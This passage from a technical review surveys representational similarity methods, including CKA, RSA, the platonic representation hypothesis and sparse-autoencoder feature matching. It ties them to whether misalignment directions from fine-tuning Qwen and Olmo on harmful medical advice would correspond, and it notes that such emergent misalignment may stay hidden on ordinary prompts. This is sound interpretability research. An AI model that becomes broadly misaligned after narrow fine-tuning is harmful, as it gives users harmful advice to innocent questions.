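The control is to run the same inputs through untrained copies of both architectures, with the same layers, pooling and search, and compare the score with the trained one. Unlike the shuffled baseline, which shows the score for two unrelated tables of numbers, the untrained baseline includes similarity that comes from the inputs and architectures without any learning. Subtracting it from the trained score leaves the part that training may explain. Some studies of language models have found a negative difference, with untrained pairs more similar than trained ones.

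As a partial alternative, Cui and colleagues use regression to remove the part of each network's similarity table that similarities among the raw inputs predict, then compute CKA on the remainder. This lowered the random pair's score to 0.43, below that of the pretrained and fine-tuned pair. The raw inputs for images are pixels, but it is less clear what should count as raw similarity for text, and removing similarity due to shared words would still leave similarity due to shared length.

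The gap between a trained network and an untrained baseline can depend on image size and normalisation, as recent comparisons with human visual cortex show. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), an untrained network matched early visual cortex better than a trained one, by 0.030, on images 224 pixels wide. At 32 pixels, the size used in training, the advantage was about zero. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) traces the untrained network's reported advantage to a normalisation convention. Without that normalisation, the overall strength of the response to each image dominated the comparison, especially for the untrained network. In a second dataset with eight people, the untrained network was never ahead under the standard normalisation. Anyone who uses an untrained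 baseline should therefore vary the inputs and the preprocessing before trusting the gap.

### Testing the scores on models with known differences

A corrected score may still measure the wrong thing. Several groups have tested for this by building sets of models with known differences and checking which scores detect them.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, took 35 vision models, all trained on the same ImageNet images, and sorted them into families by architecture and training method. A good score, they reasoned, should rate models within a family as more alike than models from different families. They measured the separation as

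$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}})}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores within or between families.

| Measure | Separation of families (d′) |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
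| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Separation falls as the fitted map becomes more flexible, which agrees with the argument that a flexible map produces agreement too easily. Combining all seven measures into one similarity network raised $d'$ to 12.42. Part of that increase may come from the combining procedure, which tends to sharpen clusters because it strengthens links that several measures support and weakens isolated ones.

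High separation between families makes RSA and CKA good at detecting that a convolutional network differs from a transformer. But if two such networks handled one task in the same way, their other differences might keep these scores from showing it.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest evaluation, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions between models that differ only in their random seed. Three check whether it can distinguish groups of models trained differently: on true or random labels, with or without altered copies of the data, and with or without a shortcut, an artificial clue that reveals the answer. The last checks whether the measure rates layers as less similar when they are further apart in a network.

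No measure did well everywhere. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes was always in the top half. Small choices in preparing the matrices also mattered. On BERT models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, Procrustes scored 0.49 (1 is perfect) at separating true-label from random-label training. It scored 0.86 when the researchers skipped the step that scales both matrices to the same overall size.

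The shortcut test comes closest to measuring whether two models get their answers in the same way. CKA had a perfect score on an image classifier but only 0.38 on the BERT models, where the best measures, all based on nearest neighbours, reached 0.64. So the measure that ranks first for language overall did poorly here at identifying which models relied on a planted clue. These tests cover only the last hidden layer, and the language models are classifiers, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters.

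Ding and colleagues, whose experiments on deleting components of BERT showed how insensitive CKA is, also tested whether similarity predicts behaviour. They took the most accurate of many versions of a model as a reference and measured how far every other version was from it in representation and in accuracy. A good similarity measure should rank the versions in the same order as their accuracy gaps. The table gives the rank correlations for language models.

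| What varies between the models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed and layer | sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random seed and deleted components | sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

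In the last three rows, the models had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers computed similarity on ordinary sentence pairs but measured accuracy on unusual ones. In the third row, the 100 models' accuracy ranged from 0 to almost 60% on pairs whose shared words suggest the wrong answer. The similarity measures detected some of that variation in accuracy, but almost none of the variation in the last two rows.

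Emergent misalignment may also not show in a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, so even a properly calibrated comparison needs prompts that bring it out.

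## The platonic representation hypothesis: what converges as models improve

The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that neural networks' representations of the world converge as the networks become more capable, even if the networks differ in design, objective and kind of data. It is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows on a wall. A photograph and a sentence can be like two shadows of one event, so good enough models of photographs and of text should learn the same statistical description of the events behind them. If so, Qwen and Olmo differ mainly because both are still imperfect, and a map between the representations of such models should get easier to find with each generation.

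*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the hypothesis without first specifying what to compare, which inputs to use, and which differences to ignore. Much of the dispute since 2024 has been about these choices.

### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with varied architectures, objectives and training data. They grouped the models by how many tasks in a standard benchmark each solved, then measured nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) within each group. Overlap was higher among models that solved more tasks.

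The main experiment in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models. It used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with the images given to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and treated each image and its caption as the same input. A high mKNN means that images close together in the vision model tend to have captions close together in the language model. Overlap with the vision models increased roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted web text. Language models that overlapped more with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, also did better on common-sense and mathematics questions.

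The highest overlap was only about 0.16. Chance is about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but on average an image and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

### Three proposed causes

The first proposed cause is task generality. Each task rules out the representations that can't support it, so fewer representations suit a hundred tasks than suit ten, and predicting web text amounts to many tasks. The second is capacity. If there is one best representation for an objective, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, while two small networks may settle on different approximations. The third is simplicity bias. Deep networks tend towards simple fits even when they are large enough to fit the data in needlessly complicated ways, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency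 grows with size.

These arguments make convergence plausible but do not establish it. The argument from tasks constrains the geometry of a network's representations much less than the information they must hold. Two networks can hold the same information and still place their inputs at different distances from each other, like the square and the stretched rectangle in the earlier example.

### A kernel fixed by co-occurrence

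Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, for an idealised world. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each kind of data records every event with its own label, such as an image or a sentence. The labelling is one-to-one, so no information is lost. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to distinguish pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If it scores each pair by the dot product of the two activation vectors, then its best solution satisfies

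$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that a nearby pair consists of $x_a$ and $x_b$, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two observations. If each makes up 10% of all observations and the two together make up 4% of nearby pairs, they co-occur four times as often as independent observations would, and their PMI is $\log 4\approx1.39$.

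One-to-one labelling doesn't change any of these probabilities, so the image learner and the text learner have the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. Centring removes the constant, so the linear CKA between them is exactly 1, and a rotation maps one representation onto the other. This is a far stronger match than the mKNN experiment could show.

Huh and colleagues illustrated the argument with colours. They learned one arrangement of colours from how often they appear near each other in images, and compared it with arrangements from language models. Both kinds roughly resembled the arrangement of colours in human perception.

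Real data do not satisfy the assumption of one-to-one labels. A caption leaves out most of a photograph, and no photograph shows what "I believe in the freedom of speech" means. Huh and colleagues suggest that the amount of shared information limits alignment, and they found higher alignment with more detailed captions. Another limitation is that the proof covers contrastive learners, whereas Qwen and Olmo learned mainly by predicting the next token. Huh and colleagues also note that researchers' preference for human-like systems may itself make models similar, and that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge at all.

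### Distances or only neighbours

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same 1,024 inputs with 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, and calibrated the scores by shuffling, as the previous section describes. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mKNN it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mostly on the distances between nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration. So as the language models became more capable, their representations matched those of the vision models more closely in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours are.

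Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhood relations. They say it refines the platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, because models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but not the reverse. They found little evidence of global convergence but did not rule it out.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, suspect that the calibration itself removed the CKA trend. They order tests of agreement by strictness in a lattice, where some tests are not comparable. Agreement on all distances implies agreement on their order, which implies agreement on neighbours. The platonic claim is at the top of this lattice, but the mKNN evidence for it is near the bottom.

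They object to how the calibration searches over layers. Suppose that the best-matching layers of a small language model and a vision model have a CKA of 0.50. Shuffling gives 0.10 for those two layers, but 0.20 for another pair with higher effective dimension. The calibration uses the highest shuffled score, 0.20, so the calibrated score is $(0.50-0.20)/(1-0.20)\approx0.38$. For a larger language model, the best score is 0.55, and shuffling gives 0.12 for those layers but 0.40 for another pair. The calibrated score falls to 0.25, although calibrating at the best-matching layers alone would have shown a rise from 0.44 to 0.49.

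Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Highest CKA over layers, raw | The same, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the shuffled one. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

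That seems right, though their own evidence is also shaky. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. They had also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum would not reverse the trend, but in LLaMA-1 it did. And in BLOOMZ's middle layers, leaving out the step that clips extreme activations changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the mKNN trend from 0.84 to −0.92. Since one preprocessing step can reverse the trend, a trend in a single family is weak evidence for either side. Calibrating the maximum is still a valid test of whether two models have any related layers, but using the rescaled scores to rank models of different sizes is a problem.

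*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* makes a different objection, that mKNN and CKA differ in two respects at once. mKNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two, the study compares minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of $n-1$ links that joins all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length, so it covers the whole dataset, and one can compare which links two trees share without comparing the lengths. After calibration, the overlap between trees generally rose with capability, as mKNN did. The study then gave each shared link the weight

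$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. As $\tau$ fell, the agreement weakened and its trend flattened, for neighbours and trees alike. The study concludes that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances.

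Both parts of this conclusion need qualifying. The study treats $\tau=0.01$ as a moderate setting, but at that value a 1% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.37 and a 10% difference to 0.00007. Distances could agree quite well and still fail that test. The trees are also less global than they seem, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were nearest-neighbour links. The remaining links agreed more often than chance, but their agreement had no established trend with model size.

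The vision and language models order many distances differently. Shi and colleagues tested whether the models agree on the order and differ only in scale by fitting the best increasing function from one model's squared distances to the other's. This function explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight line did.

### Larger datasets and newer models

With only 1,024 inputs, an input's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, the only other car may be the nearest neighbour in both the vision model and the language model. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model, so the two no longer match even though both are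 sensible.

When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million inputs, mKNN between DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The vision-language score was stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection, about the same proportion as in the original test, which used 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs. With a million inputs, stronger language models no longer matched vision models better on the ten nearest neighbours, but they still did on the nearest 1%.

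Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed number of neighbours covers ever shorter distances as the collection grows, so at least part of the fall comes from testing similarity at a finer scale. Koepke and colleagues would probably agree, since they object that the original test was too coarse. The "local" neighbourhoods in the Aristotelian hypothesis are therefore fairly large. Image and text models agree on broad categories, but much less on which items within them are most similar.

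The upward trend may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the original study. On benchmarks of science questions, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic, the original trend line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than their average would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. The vision models may have limited alignment because the study did not improve them along with the language models, although the levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

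Results differ for pairs of language models, the relevant comparison for Qwen and Olmo. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of ImageNet photographs and compared how each model arranged the photographs within a class, such as one breed of dog. The RSA scores between models of different families were 0.94 to 0.98, so language models from different companies can share quite fine distinctions. By RSA over the whole dataset, vision and language models reached only 51 to 58% of the agreement that vision models have with one another. The language models read the same captions and had probably trained on much of the same web text, which can explain their agreement without appealing to a common reality.

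### What the training pairs contribute

A model's training objective, as well as its capability, can bring it closer to another model. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn to give paired inputs similar vectors, with an extra condition that stops them from giving every input the same vector. Their 109-million-parameter text model learned to pair different texts about the same web image. Its mKNN with the vision model DINOv2 was 0.184, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 660 times as many parameters. On the same texts, pairing reached a given alignment with 42 times fewer training examples than next-token prediction. A small model with few of Qwen's abilities can therefore be closer to a vision model than Qwen is, if its training rewards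 the right similarities.

Balestriero and LeCun also prove a version of the hypothesis. Suppose that each image and each text determines the state of the world it describes, and that an image JEPA and a text JEPA train on pairs that link the same states. If the best training solution is unique up to rotation, both networks reach it, so their representations are the same up to a rotation.

The weak point is the uniqueness claim. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, considers pairs whose two members describe exactly the same state. Suppose there are three equally likely states and a network gives each state one number, with mean 0 and variance 1 overall. One solution is $(1.22, -1.22, 0)$ and another is $(0.71, 0.71, -1.41)$. Both are perfect solutions because they give identical numbers to the two members of every pair, yet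 they are uncorrelated. The only rotation for single numbers is a change of sign, which doesn't turn one solution into the other.

This objection doesn't apply to the theorem if some pairs join different but related states, because the objective then favours particular solutions. Li also points out that captions omit information, so the experiments don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions in any case. Their results are still evidence that the choice of training pairs matters.

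### Shared attributes with different strengths

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an account of why neighbours might converge while distances don't. They propose that models share a list of attributes for each input, and that each model encodes the list in its own way:

$$f(x)=A\,\bigl(z(x)\odot m(x)\bigr)+\eta(x).$$

Here $z(x)$ is a long list of zeros and ones that marks the few attributes input $x$ has. It is the same for every model, but the other terms depend on the model. The list $m(x)$ gives each attribute's strength, the columns of $A$ are the attributes' directions, and $\eta(x)$ is noise. The symbol $\odot$ means that $z(x)$ and $m(x)$ are multiplied entry by entry.

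If the directions are nearly perpendicular and there is little noise, the dot product of two inputs depends almost entirely on the attributes they share. Suppose a prompt's vector has length one and combines ten attributes of equal strength. Another prompt that shares eight of them, at the same strengths, has a dot product of 0.8 with it, and one that shares only the other two has a dot product of 0.2. A second model might put more weight on those two, which could change the dot products to 0.6 and 0.4. The distances would be quite different, but the nearest neighbour would be the same. Bangachev and colleagues prove more generally that inputs with enough attributes in common are close in every model with little noise, provided the strengths stay within fixed limits.

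They tested the proposal by training sparse autoencoders on many models and comparing the sparse activations, which often agreed more across vision and language than the original dense activations did. That fits the idea of shared attributes, though a latent need not correspond to one. They also compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words, and found more agreement on frequent words than on rare ones. The disagreement grew roughly with one over the square root of the word's frequency, as expected if each model had estimated the word's position from a limited sample.

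On their account, width also has a real effect, because attributes should interfere less in a wider layer. Across 30 models, the dictionary directions did become closer to perpendicular as width increased. So wider models may actually be more alike, as well as having higher CKA by chance, and shuffling corrects only for the increase due to chance.

### Directions that change the output

The studies so far compared where inputs lie in a layer. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, instead compared which directions in a layer push a model towards which words. They start from the Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate of the final layer changes when one nudges each coordinate of layer $l$. They average it over many texts to get $J_l$, adding up the effects on the current and later tokens. Each word $t$ then gets the vector

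$$v_t=J_l^\top u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the word's unembedding vector. To a first approximation, $v_t$ is the direction in layer $l$ that most increases the score of word $t$.

Murphy and Brostow computed these vectors for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families, including Qwen3 and OLMo-2. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, the average debiased CKA between the sets of vectors rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words gave 0.002. The unembedding vectors alone gave 0.64, and replacing the trained layers with random ones while keeping the trained unembeddings gave 0.57. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the vocabulary, and the trained layers add the rest. Within families, agreement grew with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

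They then tested whether a rotation could carry these directions from one model to another. They fitted it on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they measured the side effects on 2,499 other words. In late layers, the side effects of a transferred vector had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own vector for the same word. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.78, so the rotation's correlation was 92% as high.

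Next-token training alone would allow two models to differ by any invertible linear map, so a rotation needs explaining. Murphy and Brostow point to the normalisation in front of each layer, which prevents later weights from undoing a stretch. This fixes the angles within each model but doesn't explain why two models should have similar angles, which they tentatively attribute to the platonic hypothesis.

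The agreement is also far from complete. Pushing two models with each model's own vector for the same word produced side effects with a rank correlation of only about 0.45. Between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text, a rotation transferred only 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. The main tests used base models, which have had no chat training, and single-token words. Averaging the Jacobian over texts hides any computation that occurs only in special circumstances, which could well include giving harmful advice in reply to an innocent question. Still, these results bear more directly on mechanism than agreement between activations does, because they involve what later layers do with a direction. A later section takes up the separate question of whether the models take the same steps.

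### Agreement doesn't settle what a representation means

Suppose two models have matching directions that are active on harmful medical advice and inactive on good advice. The directions might represent harm, or they might represent falsehood, overconfidence, or the kind of person who gives bad advice, if all of these occur together in the texts. The match between the models doesn't show which, because it would be equally close in each case.

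*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in the 1980s, to the platonic hypothesis. If a mental state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light, its causes alone don't determine whether it represents "dog" or "dog or horse in poor light". Similarly, scores such as CKA and mKNN show that two systems organise their inputs similarly, but they don't determine what any internal state is about or when it is in error. Landau and Keren conclude that convergence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

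The PMI argument illustrates their point. The table of dot products depends only on how often events occur together. If two events had the same pattern of co-occurrence with everything else, swapping them would leave the table unchanged, so the table can't determine which of the two events a vector stands for.

Huh and colleagues could accept most of this. Their formal claim is about a shared statistical model and doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. The objection applies when they compare their hypothesis to the view that science converges on the truth, or suggest that larger models might hallucinate less because such models approach an accurate model of reality.

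Landau and Keren also describe what a stronger claim would need. On one family of theories, a state represents whatever evolution gave it the function of indicating. That would exclude language models, but Nicholas Shea's version also allows functions that come from learning and feedback. What a state represents then depends on how later parts of the system use it and how that use contributes to success or failure at a task. A researcher would have to find the component that carries the information and trace what depends on it. For the harmful-advice direction, a researcher could find texts in which harm, falsehood and overconfidence do not all occur together, test which of them the direction follows, and see how removing the direction changes the answers.

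### What to expect of a behaviour added by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice differs in almost every respect from the training that the hypothesis is about. According to the hypothesis, models converge because they are trained on many tasks and a great deal of data. A small set of similar answers puts very little pressure on models to converge, because many different changes to a model would fit it. The model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, to give bad advice about everything, or to imitate a careless or malicious person.

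The hypothesis suggests that Qwen and Olmo have similar representations before fine-tuning. If they already represent harmful advice in similar ways, and if fine-tuning mainly makes each model use that existing representation, then a map fitted on ordinary text should carry one model's misalignment direction roughly onto the other's. This prediction depends heavily on the second condition, which the hypothesis does little to support. Simplicity bias might lead both models to make the smallest change that fits the examples, but which change is smallest depends on the model's weights and the fine-tuning method. The findings on word frequency also suggest that if harmful advice in the style of a helpful assistant was rare in pretraining, the two models may represent it less similarly than they represent common topics.

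Narrow training can also reduce similarity. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a vision model trained on images and their captions, aligned less well with language models after it was fine-tuned to classify ImageNet pictures. That fine-tuning was a much larger intervention than training on a few thousand bad answers, which may barely change a similarity score computed on ordinary text.

The hypothesis doesn't predict how often either model will misbehave, or which questions will trigger the misbehavior. Finding that the two misalignment directions are unrelated wouldn't count much against it, because Huh and colleagues accept that training for a special purpose can produce shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

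## Matching sparse-autoencoder features across models

A similarity score for a whole layer can easily miss the effect of fine-tuning on harmful advice. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a finer comparison. If one latent in Qwen and one in Olmo both respond to harmful medical advice, a researcher can compare just those two. Deciding which latents correspond across the two models is the hard part.

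### Why single neurons match poorly

Matching neurons would be simpler, but Li and colleagues found in 2015 that many AlexNet units had no good partner in another copy of the network. Superposition could cause this even if both networks represent exactly the same features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out how. Let $Z$ be a table of feature values, with one row for each input and one column for each feature. Each network mixes the features into its neurons in its own way:

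$$Y_a = ZA_a,\qquad Y_b = ZA_b.$$

Column $i$ of $A_a$ lists how much of each feature goes into neuron $i$. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and each column has length one, the correlation between two neurons is the dot product of their columns.

Suppose a neuron in the first network represents feature 1 alone, and its best match in the second mixes features 1, 2 and 3 equally. Their correlation is $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$, and for a mixture of $n$ features it would be $1/\sqrt n$. Or suppose the first network puts features 1 and 2 on one neuron and features 3 and 4 on the next, while the second network groups 2 with 3 and 4 with 5. Then no pair of neurons correlates above 0.5, although the two networks represent the same features.

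Superposition also affects similarity scores that don't match neurons. Linear CKA compares the networks' tables of dot products, which here have the form $YY^\top=ZAA^\top Z^\top$. The matrix $AA^\top$ measures how much each pair of feature directions overlaps, which can differ between networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives how these differences lower RSA, linear CKA and linear regression scores between networks with identical features. So if Qwen and Olmo had a low CKA, the reason might be that they represent the same features with different overlaps.

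Sparse coding can recover the features exactly, up to their order and sign, if few are active at once and the mixing keeps them distinguishable. Longon and colleagues tested this on small networks that had to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two networks of the same size, trained from different random weights, arranged their common features so differently that almost no neuron in one had a partner in the other with a correlation above 0.5. Comparing SAE latents instead of neurons raised the match sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, to nearly 1 for those with 32. The match got worse for the networks with 8 neurons, perhaps because they had room for only some of the features and stored different ones.

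### Pairing the latents of two autoencoders

The true features were known in those small networks, but with language models researchers have only the latents, which come in an arbitrary order. They usually run the same text through both models and correlate the activations of every latent in one SAE with those of every latent in the other. For two SAEs with 16,384 latents each, that is about 268 million correlations.

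There are two common ways to turn the correlations into pairs. Best-match pairing gives each latent in the first SAE its most correlated latent in the second, so several latents can have the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. For example, suppose latent $a_1$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $b_1$ and 0.8 with $b_2$, while $a_2$ has 0.8 with $b_1$ and 0.1 with $b_2$. Best-match pairing matches both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$. The Hungarian algorithm pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, even though $a_1$ and $b_1$ are the most correlated pair, because this gives a total of 1.6 instead of 1.0.

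Lan and colleagues used best-match pairing and then filtered the results. They dropped a pair if:

- either latent had punctuation, a space, a line break or a special token among its five strongest activations;
- the two latents had no token in common among their top five;
- the correlation was below 0.1;
- another latent had the same partner.

They then stacked the decoder directions of the surviving latents into two matrices, one for each model, with paired latents in the same row, and computed SVCCA and RSA on these matrices. The rows are latents instead of the inputs used throughout the earlier sections, so the scores measure whether latents that lie close together in one model have partners that lie close together in the other. For a baseline, they shuffled the pairs.

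The pairing step is less reliable for rare latents. For the Gemma models, the researchers used 22,500 tokens, so a latent active on one token in 10,000 would be active about twice. Any latent in the other SAE that happened to be active on the same two tokens would correlate strongly with it. The researchers also tried 90,000 tokens on the Pythia models and got broadly similar scores, but a latent this rare would still be active only about nine times.

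### Similar arrangements among the latents that match

Lan and colleagues compared Pythia 70M with Pythia 160M, one generation of Gemma 2B with another, Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, one version of Llama 8B with another, and each of two Gemma models with its chat version. The table gives three of the results.

| Models | Layers | Latents kept | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled pairs | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
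| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 11 and 21 | typically about 20% | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 |
| Gemma 1 2B and its chat version | 12 and 12 | about 50% | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.30 | not given | not given |

Nearly all the Pythia and Gemma comparisons scored above chance, except those involving the first layer. Middle layers resembled each other most. Layers 2 and 3 of the six-layer Pythia model were closest to layers 4 to 7 of the twelve-layer one.

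The researchers had proposed that one model's space of latents resembles another's up to a rotation. For Gemma 2, the SVCCA score of 0.70 means that a linear map would relate the main directions of the two sets of latents fairly well, but SVCCA doesn't register unequal stretching of those directions. RSA is a stricter test of the proposal because it compares distances between latents, which a rotation preserves. The RSA score of 0.195 is a weak correlation, though far above the 0.0004 for shuffled pairs, so it supports the proposal much less.

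They also looked at latents for particular concepts. They had GPT-4 list words for categories such as emotions or countries, then selected paired latents with one of those words among their top five tokens. The table compares layer 3 of Pythia 70M with layer 5 of Pythia 160M, and layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B with layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. Scores for shuffled pairs are in brackets.

| Category | Latent pairs, Pythia | SVCCA, Pythia | RSA, Pythia | SVCCA, Gemma |
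|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.10 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.09 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.22 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.10 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.18 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.46 | 0.60 (0.12) |

All but one of the SVCCA scores are clearly above chance (the exception is countries in Gemma, $p=0.07$). But the categories are lists of words. Of the 24 Pythia 70M latents for emotions, four respond to "free" and four to "pain". The study also doesn't compare each category with equally well correlated latents from outside it, though Lan and colleagues suggest this for future work. Without that comparison, one can't tell whether latents for emotions are arranged more similarly across models than any other 24 well-matched pairs.

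### How the filters change the claim

Each SAE in the Pythia comparison above has 32,768 latents. Keeping only pairs that share meaningful top tokens leaves 8,170 pairs, and removing duplicate partners leaves 4,796, or 15% of the latents. The final share ranges from 6% to 23% across all pairs of layers in the two Pythia models, and from 8% to 28% for the two generations of Gemma 2B. So the scores describe a minority of latents, which the researchers selected because their partners are active on the same tokens.

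The researchers chose the pairs by their activations and scored them by their decoder directions. This isn't circular, because latents with similar activations need not have similarly arranged directions. But the filters have a large effect on the score. In one pair of Pythia layers, removing duplicate partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. In a test with two SAEs trained on the same one-layer model, dropping latents for full stops and padding raised it from 0.73 to 0.94, while dropping latents for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73.

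Lan and colleagues think that the discarded pairs were mostly wrong. A model's activation at a punctuation mark can carry information about the words before it, so a latent that is active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may represent names, and one active on the same mark after "that cat ate" may represent food. Correlating activations on a small sample could easily pair these two latents. That explanation is plausible, and such wrong pairs would make the unfiltered score too low. But the discarded latents may also include some that the two models encode differently, and the filtered score can't distinguish those from latents that were paired wrongly.

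The filters may remove latents that matter for misaligned behaviour. A latent for "the word July" has an obvious top token and will usually pass, but a latent for harmful advice in a helpful tone has no characteristic word and might be most active at a full stop or line break after the advice. The filters would then remove it from both models. A high score among the remaining latents is therefore weak evidence that such latents match.

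The vocabulary could also account for part of the agreement. Latents for "July" and "August" probably lie close together in any model that gives those words similar vectors, and Lee and colleagues had found that models in some families arrange their word vectors alike. As a control, Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a Pythia 70M with random weights except for its token embeddings. Only about 1% of the latents matched those of the trained Pythia, compared with 2 to 4% between trained models with SAEs of the same quality, and the scores were very low. This shows that not just any network would match. Comparing two random networks with each other would be closer to the untrained baseline.

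### Two autoencoders for one model

Some mismatches between models come from the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

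Only 42% of the SAE latents for Pythia 160M were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with four times as many latents, the share was 30%. Training more SAEs increased the overlap only slowly. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Best-match pairing gave essentially the same share as the Hungarian algorithm, so the pairing method doesn't explain the low overlap.

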